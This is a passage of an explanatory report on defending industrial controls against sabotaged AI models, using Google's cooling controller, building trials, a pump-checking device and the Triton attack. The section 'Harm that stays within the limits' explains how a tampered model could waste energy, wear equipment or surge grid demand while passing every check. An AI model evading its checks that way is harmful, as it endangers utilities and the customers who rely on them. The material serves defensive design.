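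Article 15 of the AI Act is the only one of these rules that explicitly deals with poisoned data and tampered pre-trained models. It was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed it, according to The National Law Review. It will now apply from December 2027 to AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and from August 2028 to AI built into products such as machinery. The article requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which on a literal reading excludes the supplier's own staff. A model that adjusts pump speeds only to save energy may not count as a safety component, in which case Article 15 would not apply to it.

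## Google's cooling controller and the Triton attack: limits outside the model

Tests, signatures and approval rules can all let a sabotaged model through, so a plant also needs limits that hold whatever the model commands. Google described such limits in 2018, after it gave a trained model direct control of the cooling in several data centres. These limits protect a plant only if attackers cannot change them. In the 2017 Triton attack, attackers got into the system meant to shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant in an emergency. The plant escaped damage partly because the malware contained mistakes.

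### A model in direct control

From 2016 a model recommended cooling settings to Google's operators, who decided whether to use them. The recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). But the operators found that carrying them out took too much effort, and asked whether the savings were possible without manual work. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the system that followed. It repeats these steps every five minutes:

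1. The model, which runs in the cloud, receives readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Its neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The system discards combinations in which it has low confidence or that break safety limits set by the operators.
4. It sends the data centre the settings with the lowest predicted energy use.
5. The data centre's own control system checks them against a second set of limits before carrying them out.

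Operators can leave AI control at any time, and conventional rules then take over. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid jolting the equipment.

These protections would not all survive sabotage. The confidence estimate comes from the model, so someone who altered the model could make it confident in a harmful command. Someone who controlled the cloud computers could probably remove the first set of limits. The local check would still work, as long as the same intruder could not change it.

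Google reported that the saving grew from 12% to around 30% over nine months, compared with the data centres' past performance. This comparison can't fully separate the model's effect from other changes. Google had restricted the model to a narrower range of settings and accepted that this might reduce the savings.

### The building trials and later systems

A more careful test followed at two sites, a university campus and a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, alternated daily between a trained controller and conventional rules written by Trane, a building-controls company. They compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand, and found energy savings of about 9% and 13%.

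The trials also showed how hard it is to write good limits. The controller had to respect 59 limits on its commands and 24 on future sensor readings. Building managers could easily recognise a bad situation but struggled to list all of them in advance. One temperature limit depended on six other values. Sometimes the limits conflicted and left no permitted command, so the engineers had to find the conflict and relax a limit.

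The 24 limits on future readings relied on the model's own predictions, so they would give little protection if someone sabotaged the model. The building's control system also ran its own safety checks and could change a command before it reached the equipment. These checks were especially important because the developers retrained the model every day, too often for anyone to examine each new version thoroughly.

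*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists similar systems. The telecoms company TELUS and Canada's Vector Institute launched one to control temperatures at TELUS network sites, and another began controlling the heating and cooling of a large commercial building in Northern Europe in 2020.

Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes Google's system as deployed across the company's worldwide fleet, but it dates this from 2016, when the model only gave advice, and repeats the 40% figure, so the article is weak evidence of how many data centres the model controls now. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because it requires a public primary source on the type of controller. This may be too strict, since Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind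 or Google, call their reinforcement learning algorithm similar to the one in the data centres. Whether the controller uses reinforcement learning hardly matters to a saboteur, because either type can have weights to alter.

### A separate check on the pump

The same principle works for the controller that holds a district's water pressure at 4 bar. The utility puts a small device between the model and the pump, with a program short enough for an engineer to read in full. Once a minute, the device passes the model's command, clips it to the nearest permitted value or rejects it. It has three rules:

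- The pump speed must stay between 30% and 85%.
- The speed may change by at most 5 percentage points a minute.
- If a pressure gauge wired only to this device reads below 3.5 or above 5 bar, the device ignores the model and uses a simple pressure rule.

If the current speed is u%, the permitted range for the next minute runs from the larger of 30% and (u − 5)% to the smaller of 85% and (u + 5)%. At 60%, the range is 55% to 65%.

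| Model's command | What the device does | Pump speed after one minute |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | Passes it | 62% |
| 100% | Clips it | 65% |
| 0% | Clips it | 55% |
| 13,107%, or something that isn't a number | Rejects it | 60%; after three rejections in a row, the simple rule takes over |

If a sabotaged model kept sending commands for full speed, the speed would take five minutes to reach 85% and could not rise higher. The limit on the rate of change also prevents water hammer, a surge that can burst a pipe when the flow changes suddenly.

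Limiting the speed isn't enough, because the pressure also depends on how much water people are using. Suppose the pump would produce 8 bar at full speed with every tap closed. Pressure rises roughly with the square of the speed, so at 85% the pump would produce 8 × 0.85² = 5.8 bar, which is above the 5 bar limit. A speed limit of 79% would keep the pressure just below 5 bar but might leave too little water for the morning peak. With its own pressure gauge, the device can allow 85% in the morning and still act if the pressure rises too high at night.

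The device has to be secured separately from the model. The maintenance login for the model's settings should not give access to it, and changing its limits should require a physical key at the pumping station. Its separate gauge also protects against false readings sent to the model. A spring-loaded relief valve on the pipe would add protection that does not rely on software.

### Harm that stays within the limits

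A saboteur who knows the limits can train the model to do harm while staying inside them, most simply by wasting energy. The power needed to move water is proportional to pressure times flow, so holding the pressure at 4.8 bar instead of 4.0 takes about 20% more energy for the same amount of water. The higher pressure also makes leaks worse.

Wear is harder to notice. On a quiet night with almost every tap closed, the model could swing the pump between 68% and 78%, moving the pressure between about 3.7 and 4.9 bar. At four minutes per swing up and down, six hours a night would add up to about 33,000 pressure cycles a year, and every command would pass the check. A limit on how often the speed may reverse would help. Luo and colleagues used a similar rule to stop chillers from switching on and off more than once every two hours, but it would still have let a saboteur switch a chiller twelve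 times a day when it needed to switch only once or twice.

The third kind of harm comes from many sites acting together. A pump's power use rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so a 50-kilowatt pump that goes from 68% to 78% draws about 8 kilowatts more. If 10,000 such pumps did this together, demand on the grid would jump by 80 megawatts in two minutes. A large national grid could absorb that, but a small island's might not. No single device could detect the problem, because its own pump would still be within limits. Each device could delay increases by a random number of minutes, which would spread out the jump but also slow the response to real demand.

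Tighter limits reduce all three kinds of harm, but they also reduce the benefit of the model. If the device allowed only 3.9 to 4.1 bar, it would greatly limit both the harm a saboteur could do and the amount the model could save.

### How attackers reached a safety system

Industrial plants have used separate protection of this kind for decades. A safety instrumented system is a controller whose only task is to bring the plant to a safe state when a reading such as temperature or pressure crosses a limit. At the Saudi plant, Triconex safety controllers made by Schneider Electric protected the burners and the sulphur recovery equipment, where a malfunction could have caused explosions or released toxic gas. Hart Energy's *Russian Agents Charged Targeting US Nuclear Plant, Saudi Oil Refinery* says earlier reports named the plant as Petro Rabigh, on the Red Sea coast.

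The fullest public account of the attack comes from a US indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a research institute of the Russian defence ministry. An indictment contains allegations that prosecutors still have to prove. Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* gives this sequence:

1. In May 2017 the attackers entered the company's office network. The indictment doesn't explain how.
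2. They moved to a server that stored the plant's operating records and was connected to its control network.
3. Using stolen passwords, they went from there to an engineering workstation connected to the safety controllers.
4. They found that some controllers had a physical key turned to "program", the position that allows changes.
5. They installed malware, now known as Triton or Trisis, on one of these controllers, and within minutes the plant shut down.
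6. Weeks later they installed a new version on another controller in program mode. It copied itself to more controllers within hours, and the plant shut down again.

The attackers then went back to look for records of how the plant had responded to the shutdown. According to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, they tried and failed in 2018 to break into a US company that owned similar refineries.

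### What Triton changed, and why the plant stopped

Triton altered the firmware in the controllers' memory, which gave the attackers complete remote control of the safety system, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). The attackers could have prevented a shutdown when the plant needed one.

It is less clear whether the attackers had got that far. The Department of Justice alleges that they designed Triton to let the plant run unsafely while it appeared normal. According to Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric*, the company concluded that "a real attack probably never took place", because a mistake in unfinished malware had tripped the controllers. Researchers had not found any code that would have caused the physical damage. Both accounts could be true if the attackers were still preparing. Disabling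 a safety system doesn't cause an explosion unless something else pushes the plant into a dangerous state. Dragos, in *TRISIS Malware* (2017), considered this much harder than forcing a shutdown, since it takes detailed knowledge of the particular plant.

Each Triconex controller has three processors that run the same program and vote on every output. If one disagrees with the other two, the controller takes it out of service. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) says the safety system began a safe shutdown when a check of its code failed, and the FBI also blames bugs in the malware. The plant was lucky. Voting protects against a fault in one processor, but if the attackers had put the same working code into all three, their outputs would have agreed.

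The designers also deserve credit for building the system to stop the plant when something was wrong with the controllers themselves. Dragos points out that attackers can breach a safety system's security without making the plant unsafe, if the system still fails safe.

A water pump can't use the same safe state, because stopping it cuts off customers. The device that checks the model should fall back to the simple pressure rule and keep the pump running. An attacker could still trigger the fallback, but the utility would lose some energy savings and keep its water supply.

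### The separation the plant had neglected

The safety system shared a network with the plant's ordinary controls, against established good practice, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*. Dragos explains that companies do this because a shared network saves on wiring and support and lets operators see safety readings on their normal screens. But an intruder who reaches the ordinary controls can then attack the safety system directly.

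Dragos describes several ways to separate the safety system from the ordinary controls. The safety system and its engineers' workstation can sit behind a firewall that lets readings out and blocks incoming commands. Engineers then have to go to the workstation to change the safety program, which is a modest inconvenience because those changes are rare. A data diode, hardware that carries data in only one direction, is stricter. A completely separate network is stricter still, though the ordinary controls may then lose useful readings.

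The key was a second barrier, and turning it back to "run" would have made the attack much harder. The podcast Darknet Diaries says someone had left six controllers in program mode, and suggests laziness, since reaching them from the control room took ten minutes. That explanation is a guess, but people will often skip a safeguard that requires a twenty-minute round trip. The FBI recommends an alarm on operators' screens whenever a safety controller is in program mode, which is cheaper than a new network. It also advises regular checks of who holds the keys.

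A model in the cloud makes separation harder, because its commands have to get into the plant. An outward-only link cannot protect the equipment that receives those commands, but it can protect the device that checks them if that device takes each command as a simple electrical signal and has no other incoming connection. The utility may want to let its supplier adjust the limits remotely, especially if the limits need as much correction as they did in the building trials. Remote access would create the kind of connection the attackers used at the Saudi plant.

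### What the December 2025 guidance advises

The guidance from CISA and its partners is firmest about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, partly because they can produce plausible but false information. It is unclear whether the warning extends to small predictive models, because the same guidance lists maintaining a known safe state among the uses of AI in PLCs. A utility would be wise to keep every trained model out of its safety system, since the main advantage of a simple check is that an engineer can read it.

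The agencies do not expect a person to approve every command. Where AI actively updates control logic, they suggest that human intervention be triggered by a safety threshold, a reading from an alternative sensor or a change in the plant's state. Operators should decide in advance when to switch back to conventional control, such as when the AI's performance falls too low. Emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. The agencies also want logs to record the AI's actions under a separate identity, so that investigators can distinguish them from a person's.

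This advice is voluntary, and it is better suited to a model that fails than to one a saboteur has trained to stay just inside the thresholds. The agencies also recommend monitoring for unusual behaviour, which might detect a pump that changes speed every two minutes all night.

### Lost skills and fast decisions

One objection to relying on fallback is that people get worse at running a plant they rarely run. CISA and its partners advise maintaining those skills and training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and what they can see and hear.

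In the building trials, control passed between the model and the conventional rules every day for months, which suggests a way to keep the automatic fallback in working order. A utility could use its simple fallback rule one day in thirty. If the model normally saved 10% of the energy, the average saving would fall to about 9.7%. Staff would still need separate practice at running the pumps by hand. That is riskier because a mistake could affect customers, so the utility should start with a simulator or a station that has a spare pump.

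Another objection is that human approval is too slow. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and approving them at two minutes each would take 9.6 hours. Google's operators had already found it too much work to carry out the model's recommendations themselves. Someone who approves hundreds of sensible commands will probably also stop reading them carefully, so a harmful one could get through.

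People can instead approve settings that rarely change, such as the pressure limits, and let the device enforce them on every command. Some equipment has to act too quickly for people to approve each command. A battery that steadies the grid may have to respond within a second, so its owner has to decide beforehand how much power it may deliver and how quickly that may change.
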